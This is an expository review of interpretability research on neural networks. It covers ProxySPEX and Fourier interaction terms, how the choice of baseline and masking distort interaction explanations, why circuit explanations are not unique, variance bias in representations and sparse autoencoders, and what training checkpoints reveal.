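Running a large model 38,000 times to explain one output takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that when the term for a set of inputs is large, the terms for its subsets are usually large too.

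They checked this assumption by taking the k strongest Fourier terms and measuring, for each, what fraction of its subsets with one member fewer were also among the k strongest. The average was above 80% for film reviews and image captions. Single variables inflate this score, because their only such subset is the empty set, which is normally among the k strongest. In the researchers' own example, a list containing the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3} scores 7/8, although only one of the two members of {1, 3} is on the list by itself. Scoring only pairs and larger sets would be a better test.

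ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient boosted trees, a simpler model, to predict the outputs. Each tree repeatedly splits the inputs by whether a particular variable is visible, and each new tree corrects errors left by the previous ones. Because the splits are chosen one at a time, training finds an interaction between two variables more easily if one of them also has an effect on its own. The trees can be converted exactly into Fourier terms, and about 200 of these terms keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

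The comparison below includes LASSO, a linear model that gives each variable a single weight and sets many weights to zero.

| Method | Terms it can find | Cost | Accuracy on new masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | single variables | low | stops improving as masks are added |
| Exhaustive interaction methods | all sets up to a chosen size | impractical beyond about 20 variables | similar to SPEX on short inputs |
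| SPEX | sparse terms of low degree | tens of thousands of masked inputs | needs many masks to beat LASSO |
| ProxySPEX | mainly terms whose subsets also matter | about a tenth of SPEX | about 15% to 25% better than LASSO |

Fitting the trees also takes time, so the speed-up is smaller than the reduction in model runs. Butler and colleagues measured speed-ups over SPEX of about 3× for a small language model and 5× for a larger image–text model.

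They also used the method to predict which attention heads could be removed from a Llama model without much loss of accuracy. They treated each head as a variable, switched off different combinations and measured accuracy on history questions. On new questions, the model kept more of its accuracy when ProxySPEX chose the heads to remove than when LASSO did, or when the researchers took the best of 5,000 random choices.

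ProxySPEX assumes that terms involving many inputs come with terms involving fewer of those inputs, so it does worse on functions like parity, where they don't. This assumption resembles the staircase property, which makes functions easy for gradient descent to learn. If networks learn complex terms mainly by building on simple ones, ProxySPEX should work well for most of what they learn but miss the exceptions.

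### Predicting what improves distillation

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared six distillation methods on GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models. After distillation, the students' interactions were sparser, mainly because many complex ones, involving at least a third of the words, had shrunk to almost nothing. The study is not fully independent of the Shanghai group, because co-author Wen Shen also worked on the sparsity theorem.

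The students also became somewhat more like their teachers. Before distillation, about 20% to 22% of a student's strongest tenth of interactions were also in the teacher's strongest tenth. Afterwards, 21% to 32% were, compared with 10% expected by chance. The methods that produced better students also preserved more of the teacher's strong complex interactions. Across methods, the correlation between performance and this overlap was 0.81 for complex interactions and 0.34 for simple ones.

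Wang and colleagues predicted from these results that penalising complex interactions during distillation would improve the students, and the penalty did so in most settings, including on types of instructions absent from the training data. Too strong a penalty made the students worse and reduced their overlap with the teacher. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training and observed the result.

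It is less clear that complex interactions were responsible. To limit computation, the penalty divides the words into at most three groups and treats each group as one variable. The effect of a single group is the change in output when all its words appear, which includes the effects of individual words. The penalty therefore suppresses simple interactions too, and may help by making the student respond less strongly to its input in general. Comparing it with a penalty on simple interactions alone would help separate these explanations.

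### Small changes to a prompt

The prompt-sensitivity study, also from Wen Shen's group, measured how interactions change when a prompt's formatting changes but its meaning does not, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". It covered 50 open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. When the change altered a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable.

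Low-order interactions were the most stable. Fine-tuned models, larger models and models given worked examples in the prompt were less sensitive. Dense models were also less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. In each case, most of the reduction in sensitivity was at low orders. The sensitivity score also correlated with how consistently a model answered across prompt formats. It would be more useful to predict which currently stable answers will flip under a new format, since comparing answers cannot reveal this in advance.

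The score exaggerates some changes. It divides the change in an interaction by the average of its two sizes, so every reversal of sign scores 2, the maximum. A drop from 0.11 to −0.01 gets the same score as a drop from 0.9 to −0.9.

Some of the instability may also come from the extraction. The study tunes the split between AND and OR terms, and Chen and colleagues found that two such extractions from the same model and sentences overlapped by only 21%. Extracting the interactions twice from the same prompt would provide a baseline, and only instability beyond it would come from the new format.

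## Whether interactions show the computation inside the network

A short list of interactions can reproduce a network's output without describing the steps that produced it. In their 2024 paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues nevertheless regard salient interactions as the primitive patterns a network uses to infer its answer, because the interactions are few, match the network's output on every masked input, recur across inputs and usually favour the same category. They also cite evidence that different networks share interactions. *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (He et al., 2025) relies mainly on the exact match with masked outputs to conclude that a network can be regarded as "equivalently utilizing" interactions as its primitive patterns.

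Ren and colleagues explain that a non-zero AND interaction is a property of the network's function as a whole, and that no neuron needs to model the AND relation explicitly. In the same paper, they criticise older methods that imitate a network with a simpler model, because matching outputs does not guarantee matching inference patterns. A list of interactions is also a simpler model that matches the outputs, so the same criticism applies unless the interactions' sparsity and recurrence are sufficient evidence that the inference patterns match too.

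### Two networks with identical interactions

The function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, where each input is 1 when present and 0 when masked, equals x₁(x₂ + x₃). A network can compute it in either form. The networks below use ReLU neurons.

- Network A has one neuron for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and another for ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1), and adds their outputs.
- Network B has a neuron that adds x₂ and x₃ to get s, and then computes ReLU(2x₁ + s − 2).

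Both networks output 0 when x₁ is masked. When x₁ is present, they output the number of other inputs present. They therefore have the same two interactions, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, each of size 1. The three-way interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Silencing a neuron can distinguish the networks, which no analysis of the eight masked outputs can do.

| Network | Interaction {x₁, x₂} | Interaction {x₁, x₃} |
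|---|---|---|
| A or B, intact | 1 | 1 |
| A, with the neuron for x₁ and x₂ silenced | 0 | 1 |
| B, with the neuron for x₂ + x₃ silenced | 0 | 0 |

The example also shows why finding the same interactions in different networks is weak evidence about how those networks work internally. Networks that have learned the same task well compute similar functions, so they should have similar interactions even if they compute those functions through different steps.

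A test in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* has the same limitation. Ren and colleagues trained two networks to reproduce invented AND–OR functions, then compared the strongest interactions with the terms of those functions. The overlap was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the method recovers the terms of a learned function. But the terms used for comparison came from the formula, and a network could have learned a factored version of it.

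Ren and colleagues also rewrite the list of interactions as a deeper graph. If x₅ and x₆ appear together in several interactions, the graph gives the pair its own intermediate node, which larger interactions then use. The graph looks more like a series of computing steps than the list does, but the researchers choose its nodes to shorten the description, without looking at the network's layers. They say they are studying causality between the network's input and output.

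The group is similarly cautious in other papers. Despite their evidence of transfer, Li and Zhang conclude that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of the network. Zhang and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the interaction-based explanation is not fully equivalent to the network's true function. The evidence supports the claim that interactions summarise what a network computes, but not the stronger claim that they are the steps of the computation.

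### The choice of baseline

Interactions depend on the baseline even when they are used only to describe a function. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function w(p − 2)(q − 3) and the inputs p = 3 and q = 4. If the baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, masking either variable makes the output zero, so the only interaction is between p and q, and its size is w. If both baselines are 1, the same function has four terms.

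| Variables present | Output | Interaction of exactly that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2w | 2w |
| p | −2w | −4w |
| q | −w | −3w |
| p and q | w | 6w |

With the original baselines, p and q each have a Shapley value of w/2. With baselines of 1, p's value is −w and q's is 0. Changing the baselines reverses the sign of p's apparent effect, even though the function and the input are the same.

When some baseline values are wrong, a product of variables provably produces extra interactions, all of lower order than the product itself. For example, a product of five variables with three wrong baselines produces one interaction of order five, plus three of order four, three of order three and one of order two. A poor baseline can therefore make a network that relies on a high-order pattern appear to rely mostly on lower-order ones.

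Their solution is to learn the baselines. They define the value that truly represents a variable's absence as the one that produces the fewest interactions, and search for it by penalising low-order effects. In a test on 100 invented functions whose correct baselines were all 0 or 1, the learned value was closer to the correct one at least 98% of the time, even when the search started from the wrong end of that range. On an older set of functions, the accuracy was 87% to 92%.

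They also measured how much interaction strength remained or newly appeared after masking parts of 20 images from each of two data sets, relative to the strength in the original images. (They first subtracted the strength found in white noise.)

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
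| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

These results show that the method works when a correct baseline exists. The invented functions have correct baselines because the researchers built them from patterns that switch off at known values. A photo classifier may have no such values, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people usually cannot determine the correct baselines for real images. The image test also favours the learned baselines because it scores them by interaction strength, which is close to what the method minimises.

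Interactions reproduce the network's outputs exactly under every baseline, so an exact match also cannot show which baseline is right. Learning the baseline replaces an arbitrary choice with a consistent rule, but using that rule means assuming that the simplest description is the right one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Masking can also create inputs that a network has rarely or never seen. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, found a clear case in the Go program KataGo. They examined the part that estimates each side's chance of winning, using ten stones on the board, five of each colour, as input variables. Most of the interactions they extracted were of high order.

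They traced this to unbalanced boards. In real games, the two sides have similar numbers of stones, but removing stones at random can leave one side well ahead. White's estimated advantage grows with its surplus of stones and then levels off, which produces interactions even if the arrangement of the stones doesn't matter. Suppose a score depends only on the number of extra white stones, rising by 1 for each of the first two but not for a third. The interaction among the three stones is then 2 − 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 0 = −1.

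Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting from each masked output an amount that depends only on the imbalance. They chose this amount to make the interactions as sparse as possible, and the high-order interactions became much weaker. The adjusted interactions no longer explain KataGo's full output, but they separate the effect of patterns of stones from the effect of the number of stones.

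This kind of problem would be harder to notice in an image classifier, which might react to the number of masked patches in the same way. Researchers could test for this by subtracting the average output for each number of masked patches and checking which interactions remain.

Professional players recognised some of the patterns extracted from KataGo, but others confused them. For example, one group of three stones favoured White by 1.00, while another favoured Black by 1.15. These patterns could be new knowledge about Go or a remaining effect of unnatural boards. Testing them in complete, balanced positions would help decide which.

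Ren and colleagues respond to the general objection by saying that an input may look strange to a person without confusing a network. They recommend checking whether masking creates new interactions. The check is reasonable, but it uses the same masked inputs, so it could miss a distortion that affects all of them.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), who use the method, also acknowledge in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* that common baseline values can introduce bias, citing Jain and colleagues (2022).

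*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides independent evidence by removing neurons instead of inputs. A small Qwen language model had to choose the correct capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those they take on other capital questions had almost no effect.

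The values of these neurons barely change between questions. Setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and Yavuz found no evidence that it removed information about a particular city. Masking a word or patch could mislead in the same way. A useful control would be to replace the word or patch with ones from other real inputs and check whether the interaction remains.

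### The choice of variables and the AND–OR split

An analysis can find only patterns among the variables the researcher chose, and merging variables changes those patterns. If x₂ and x₃ in the factorisation example count as one variable, the two interactions become a single interaction of size 2.

Grouping words into variables can also change their importance scores. If three words have a joint interaction of 3 and no other effects, each has a Shapley value of 1. If we treat two of the words as a single variable, that variable gets 1.5 instead of 2, the sum of the two words' separate scores. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by giving a group a share of each interaction in proportion to its size, so the pair gets two thirds of 3, or 2. This makes the scores consistent but does not show which grouping, if any, the network uses.

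The split between AND and OR terms raises a similar problem. XOR, the parity of two inputs, can be written in AND terms alone as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, with a total strength of 4, or as "x₁ or x₂" minus "x₁ and x₂", with a total strength of 2. A search for the sparsest split picks the second form, but a network could compute XOR either way.

The group defends such choices by appealing to Occam's razor. Simplicity is a good reason to choose between two accurate descriptions of a function. It would be evidence about how a network computes the function only if networks tended to compute functions in the way that is shortest to write in AND and OR terms, which nobody has shown. Reporting the AND terms alone beside the AND–OR list would at least show which conclusions depend on the split between AND and OR terms.

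### Prediction, auditing and mechanism

How much these objections matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. Interactions are most reliable for predicting a network's output when parts of a given input are masked. In that case, the baseline and the variables define what is being predicted. Researchers can test the predictions on new masks, and it does not matter which neurons produce the output.

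Auditing, which checks whether a network relies on a particular input, is harder because its conclusions are supposed to hold for real inputs. Ren and colleagues examined networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With their learned baselines, occupation mattered more than marital status. In one example, SHAP and SAGE, two widely used methods with other baselines, rated marital status as important, but SHAP did not rate occupation as important.

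The researchers consider their result more reliable partly because it fits everyday experience. But that experience is about what determines people's incomes, and the network may use different cues to predict them. An auditor could check the network directly by changing a person's marital status to other real categories and seeing how the prediction changes.

Locating a mechanism requires evidence from inside the network. Someone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour by editing a few neurons needs to know whether the network resembles A or B, because A is the only one where silencing a neuron can remove one interaction and leave the other.

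### Whether an internal explanation is unique

Looking inside a network can also leave more than one way to describe its computation. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines by its components and how they causally interact. The review notes that other descriptions are possible. In the 1990s, for example, researchers grouped the internal states of recurrent networks and described the networks as simple state machines.

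In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

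The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but not to one. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Part of this variety comes from the test. A circuit passes if it can do the task after researchers delete the rest of the network, but this does not show that the intact network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict or control the network. They found that choosing the sparsest circuit still leaves more than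 one explanation, which is another reason not to treat sparsity as evidence of mechanism.

Yavuz tested uniqueness in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that required two steps, such as identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before answering Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they take when the model answers only the first step. This changed the model's preferred answer to that of the first step, such as Simba, for 28 of 32 question–model pairs, while replacing the values of random neurons never did.

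Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in the Qwen model, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

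The experiment measured how the effect of two neurons together differs from the sum of their separate effects. This difference has the same formula as a second-order AND interaction, with neurons in place of input variables. Few pairs had a clear interaction, and adding up the separate effects predicted most of the variation between subsets. Interactions can therefore describe a network's components as well as its inputs, but researchers have to intervene on the components to measure the interactions between them.

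### Connecting an interaction to a component

A few studies link interactions among inputs to a network's internal parts. Cheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's values and extracted interactions from the classifier's output. They found that in most networks, the early and middle layers build the final interactions along with many redundant ones, which later layers remove.

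This approach could distinguish the two networks in the factorisation example. The first layer of network A already contains both products, while network B's first layer passes on only x₁ and x₂ + x₃, and no weighted sum of these two values contains an interaction. However, later layers may not use the information that the classifier can read from a layer.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples*, connect interactions to broad regions of a network. They found that complex interactions with opposing effects appear for only some training examples, and that the early layers' parameters largely determine which ones. The later layers and the architecture had much less influence. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* studies how removing parameters changes interactions, but describes its method as treating the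 network as a whole instead of dividing it into components.

None of these studies tests whether changing a particular component removes only the interaction it was predicted to produce. Such a test is feasible for about ten variables and requires the model's output on every masked input before and after the change. AND interactions are linear in the model's outputs, so computing them on the difference between the two sets of outputs gives exactly the component's contribution to each interaction. The researcher would have to keep the baseline and the AND–OR split fixed, since a new search for the sparsest split could itself change the interactions.

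The test would also need to change random components of the same kind, to show whether the effect is specific to the chosen component. Replacing a component's values with those from other real inputs, instead of zero, would avoid the problem that Yavuz found. Even if the interaction survives, the component may have produced it in the intact network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, where later layers compensate for a removed component. Measuring the later layers' response, or holding it fixed, would help rule out self-repair.

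Researchers could first check the test on a network where they already know which units compute which interactions. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network whose units compute AND relations by design, so that masking any input in a unit's set turns the unit off. If silencing units in this network removes the expected interactions, researchers could then try the test on an ordinary network, where nobody knows which components produce them.

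## How learning order shapes internal representations

Features that a network learns early tend to dominate the variation in its activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input, even when features learned later matter just as much for the output. Most searches for components to test start from activations, and many make the unreliable assumption that the most important features account for most of the variation.

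### An easy and a hard feature in one layer

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several independent features of each input, with a separate output for each feature. In the simplest experiment, an MLP received 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, but by the end of training it computed both perfectly on new inputs.

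In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the network represented each feature by predicting every unit's activation from the feature's value and calculating how much of the total variance these predictions explained. In the last layer before the outputs, where both features play the same role, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one.

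Learning order explains part of this gap. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had the larger share. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x", and each version has different intermediate results. These results take up variance that a regression on the final answer misses. When the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant bits and also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

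Common features also accounted for more variance than equally difficult rare ones, partly because a feature's variance depends on how often it is on. A feature that is on in half of the inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one that is on in a tenth has a variance of 0.09, so the rare feature accounts for less variance even if it moves the activations just as far.

The bias has exceptions. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, learned the colour of a single object before its shape but represented shape more strongly. MLPs trained with Adam and moderate dropout were slightly biased towards the hard feature. In transformers that read strings of brackets, the maximum nesting depth dominated the encoder, the part that reads the input, while a simpler feature dominated just before the output. These exceptions would make it hard to correct for the bias in a network whose features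 are unknown.

### What variance can hide

Suppose an easy feature e, a hard feature h and an irrelevant input n are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The last hidden layer has three units:

| Activation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 3e | 9 | 73% |
| 1.5n | 2.25 | 18% |
| h | 1 | 8% |

The outputs depend only on the signs of the first and third units, so the network computes both features perfectly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Here the top two components keep 92% of the variance but lose the hard feature completely, so a network reduced to those components would always compute e correctly but h only half the time. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained network, where two components preserved the easy feature perfectly but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until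 they kept at least four.

Comparisons between networks have a similar problem. Representational similarity analysis measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in one network's activations and correlates these distances with those in another network. In the example, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ in e, plus 9 if they differ in n, plus 4 if they differ in h. Over random pairs, these distances correlate at 0.96 with those of a network that represents only e, but at 0.11 with those of a network that represents only h. In the 2024 experiments, networks that computed parities could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only single-bit features.

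Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how much a feature varies in their activations. If we multiply the third unit's activation by 5 and divide its outgoing weight by 5, every output stays the same, but the hard feature's variance rises from 1 to 25, making it the top component.

Variance has some practical consequences. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's output for the hard feature with a smaller change to the activations than the easy feature required. They also trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

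Interventions like these can confirm that a direction matters, but researchers have to choose the direction first. If they choose it with PCA, they may never test the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only cause. Treating all directions equally would not help much, since most directions in the simple network don't affect its two outputs. Lampinen and colleagues instead recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that any behaviour the known features don't explain points to a missing feature.

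### Whether sparse autoencoders share the problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a layer's activations with a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a meaningful feature. Training penalises the squared reconstruction error, so missing a high-variance direction increases the loss more than missing a low-variance one. In the example above, an SAE that reproduced e and n but not h would explain 92% of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that SAEs might miss complex features for this reason, but did not test it.

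Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case of this weighting. Language models produce a few enormous activations, which can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards cut the remaining error by about a third in this model, but by less than 5% in the others they tested. A high explained-variance score can therefore hide large errors. However, the dominant direction comes from unusually large activations, not from an easy feature of a task, so the result does not show that SAEs favour simple features over complex ones.

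Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared thousands of times as often as others. All four types of sparse autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. No direction was more complex than another, so this is a bias towards frequent features, which would favour simple features only where those are also common.

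Sparsity may cause a separate bias, favouring parts of the activations that lie along a few directions over parts with equal variance spread across many. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed text in which reasoning comes with a stable cue, such as the word "wait", while the rest of the reasoning varies in many ways. Suppose the cue has size 1 along one direction and the rest has size 0.1 along each of 100 directions, so both have a total squared size of 1. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient, stopping at zero, leaves 0.8 of the cue and nothing of the rest. The analysis assumes a fixed list of directions, whereas a real SAE might learn a single direction for a common combination of them.

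The researchers then tested SAE features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. Depending on the model, layer and data, 45% to 90% of these features became active when they inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. None of the features they examined more closely tracked reasoning reliably. The selection step may partly explain this, because it favours anything that separates the two kinds of text, including typical words. The models may also have no single direction for reasoning.

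One possible remedy is whitening, which rescales activations so that every direction has equal variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) recommends it partly because it prevents a bias towards high-variance directions. In the three-unit example, whitening would make h count as much as e, but it would also make the irrelevant n count as much.

Training SAEs on the networks from the 2024 study would test this directly, because researchers know both features and that the network uses them. If the SAEs recovered the easy feature but not the hard one, and either whitening or training the hard feature first reduced the difference, variance would be the likely cause.

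### Interactions from layer to layer

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can avoid the variance problem by using a linear classifier, which can give a large weight to a low-variance unit. Such a classifier would easily find h in the example. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues used linear classifiers to extract interactions from each layer of image classifiers and BERT-type language models.

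One study compared each layer's interactions with those of the final output. If an interaction has a strength of 3 in a middle layer and 2 in the output, with the same sign, 2 counts as shared and 1 as later discarded. The shared strength, as a fraction of the output's total, started to rise in the early layers for most orders. High-order interactions remained incomplete even in late layers. In one residual network, the late layers mostly removed high-order interactions without adding new ones.

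This sequence runs through the layers of a trained network, so it is not evidence about the order of learning. A classifier can also detect only what a weighted sum can extract, so an interaction that seems to emerge in a later layer may have been present in an earlier layer in a form the classifier could not detect. Some differences between layers may also come from the search for the sparsest AND–OR split, which runs separately for each layer.

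### A small subnetwork for word pairs

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, also started from a known function, predicting the next token from the current one alone, and looked for the parts of a language model that can perform it. They froze the model's parameters, attached an adjustable switch to nearly all of them, and trained the switches to make the model's predictions match real bigram frequencies. They penalized switches for being on, which kept the selection small, and by the end each switch was either on or off. The tables that convert tokens to activations and back stayed intact.

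In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of those that could be switched off, was enough to closely approximate a bigram model. The subnetwork's surprisal for each token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.63 for the full model. In models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the match stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million parameters, regardless of the full model's size.

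The subnetwork was most compact around training step 4,000 of 143,000. This was more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams, the early stage that Belrose and colleagues detected with nonsense text. The model therefore seems to have kept improving its representation of word pairs after its predictions had begun to reflect longer patterns.

Removing the bigram subnetwork from the trained model broke it. GPT-2 large, for example, produced only line breaks. Removing the same number of random parameters, spread across the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained switches to imitate the full model with as few parameters as possible. The resulting subnetwork contained 38% of Pythia 1B's bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

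The removal test matters because finding a bigram subnetwork is weak evidence of what the layers learned. With no limit on subnetwork size, the search found one even in an untrained Pythia 1B, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers added only the trained token tables.

The effect of removing the subnetwork is also ambiguous, because removal destroyed much more than knowledge of word pairs. The largest share of the subnetwork is in the first MLP layer, and the model's first layer turns activations that represent the current token into ones closer to a prediction of the next token. Later layers probably depend on this step. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the intact model makes an intermediate bigram prediction, or that no other parameters could perform the same function. Checking whether removal hurts performance most on tokens that bigrams predict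 well would help separate the subnetwork's role in bigram prediction from its role in preparing activations for later layers.

### Using checkpoints to interpret a network

Biderman and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that interpretability research should study how mechanisms develop, not only what a finished model computes. An account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces. Developers could also use it to intervene before an unwanted behaviour becomes established.

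An early checkpoint may be easier to interpret because the network has learned less. When a language model's predictions are close to bigrams, a researcher can compare them with a table of word pairs, then look for the components that cause each later departure from the table. Chang and Bergen suggest doing something similar within a finished model, by starting from the bigram subnetwork and adding other components to see how the predictions change. In the simplified transformers of Rende and colleagues, the last attention layer started learning first, so the components that learn early need not be in early layers.

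When a component appears during training is also evidence about its role. Induction heads are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They form abruptly as a model's in-context learning improves. This timing suggests that they contribute to in-context learning but doesn't establish it, because many other things change at the same time. Biderman and colleagues describe a stronger experiment, in which researchers changed when a model developed internal representations of syntax and confirmed that this development triggered a later jump in grammatical ability.

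Checkpoints can also expose misleading explanations. Neurons that respond to only one category of image are easy to interpret, but later research found that this selectivity harms performance and is left over from early training. The untrained network is another useful control. Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even from random parameters, so an explanation that looks equally good before training does not describe something the network learned.

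Early components can change their role, which limits what can be inferred from when they appear. As language models memorise individual tasks, they rely less on induction heads to perform them. The bigram subnetwork became less compact after step 4,000. With 500,000 parameters, its correlation with bigrams fell from 0.95 to 0.92 by the end of training, and it spread further into the attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused these parameters for more nuanced predictions. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a mechanism can persist while the neurons involved change. Removing a component at several checkpoints, not only when it first appears, would show whether it still has the same role.
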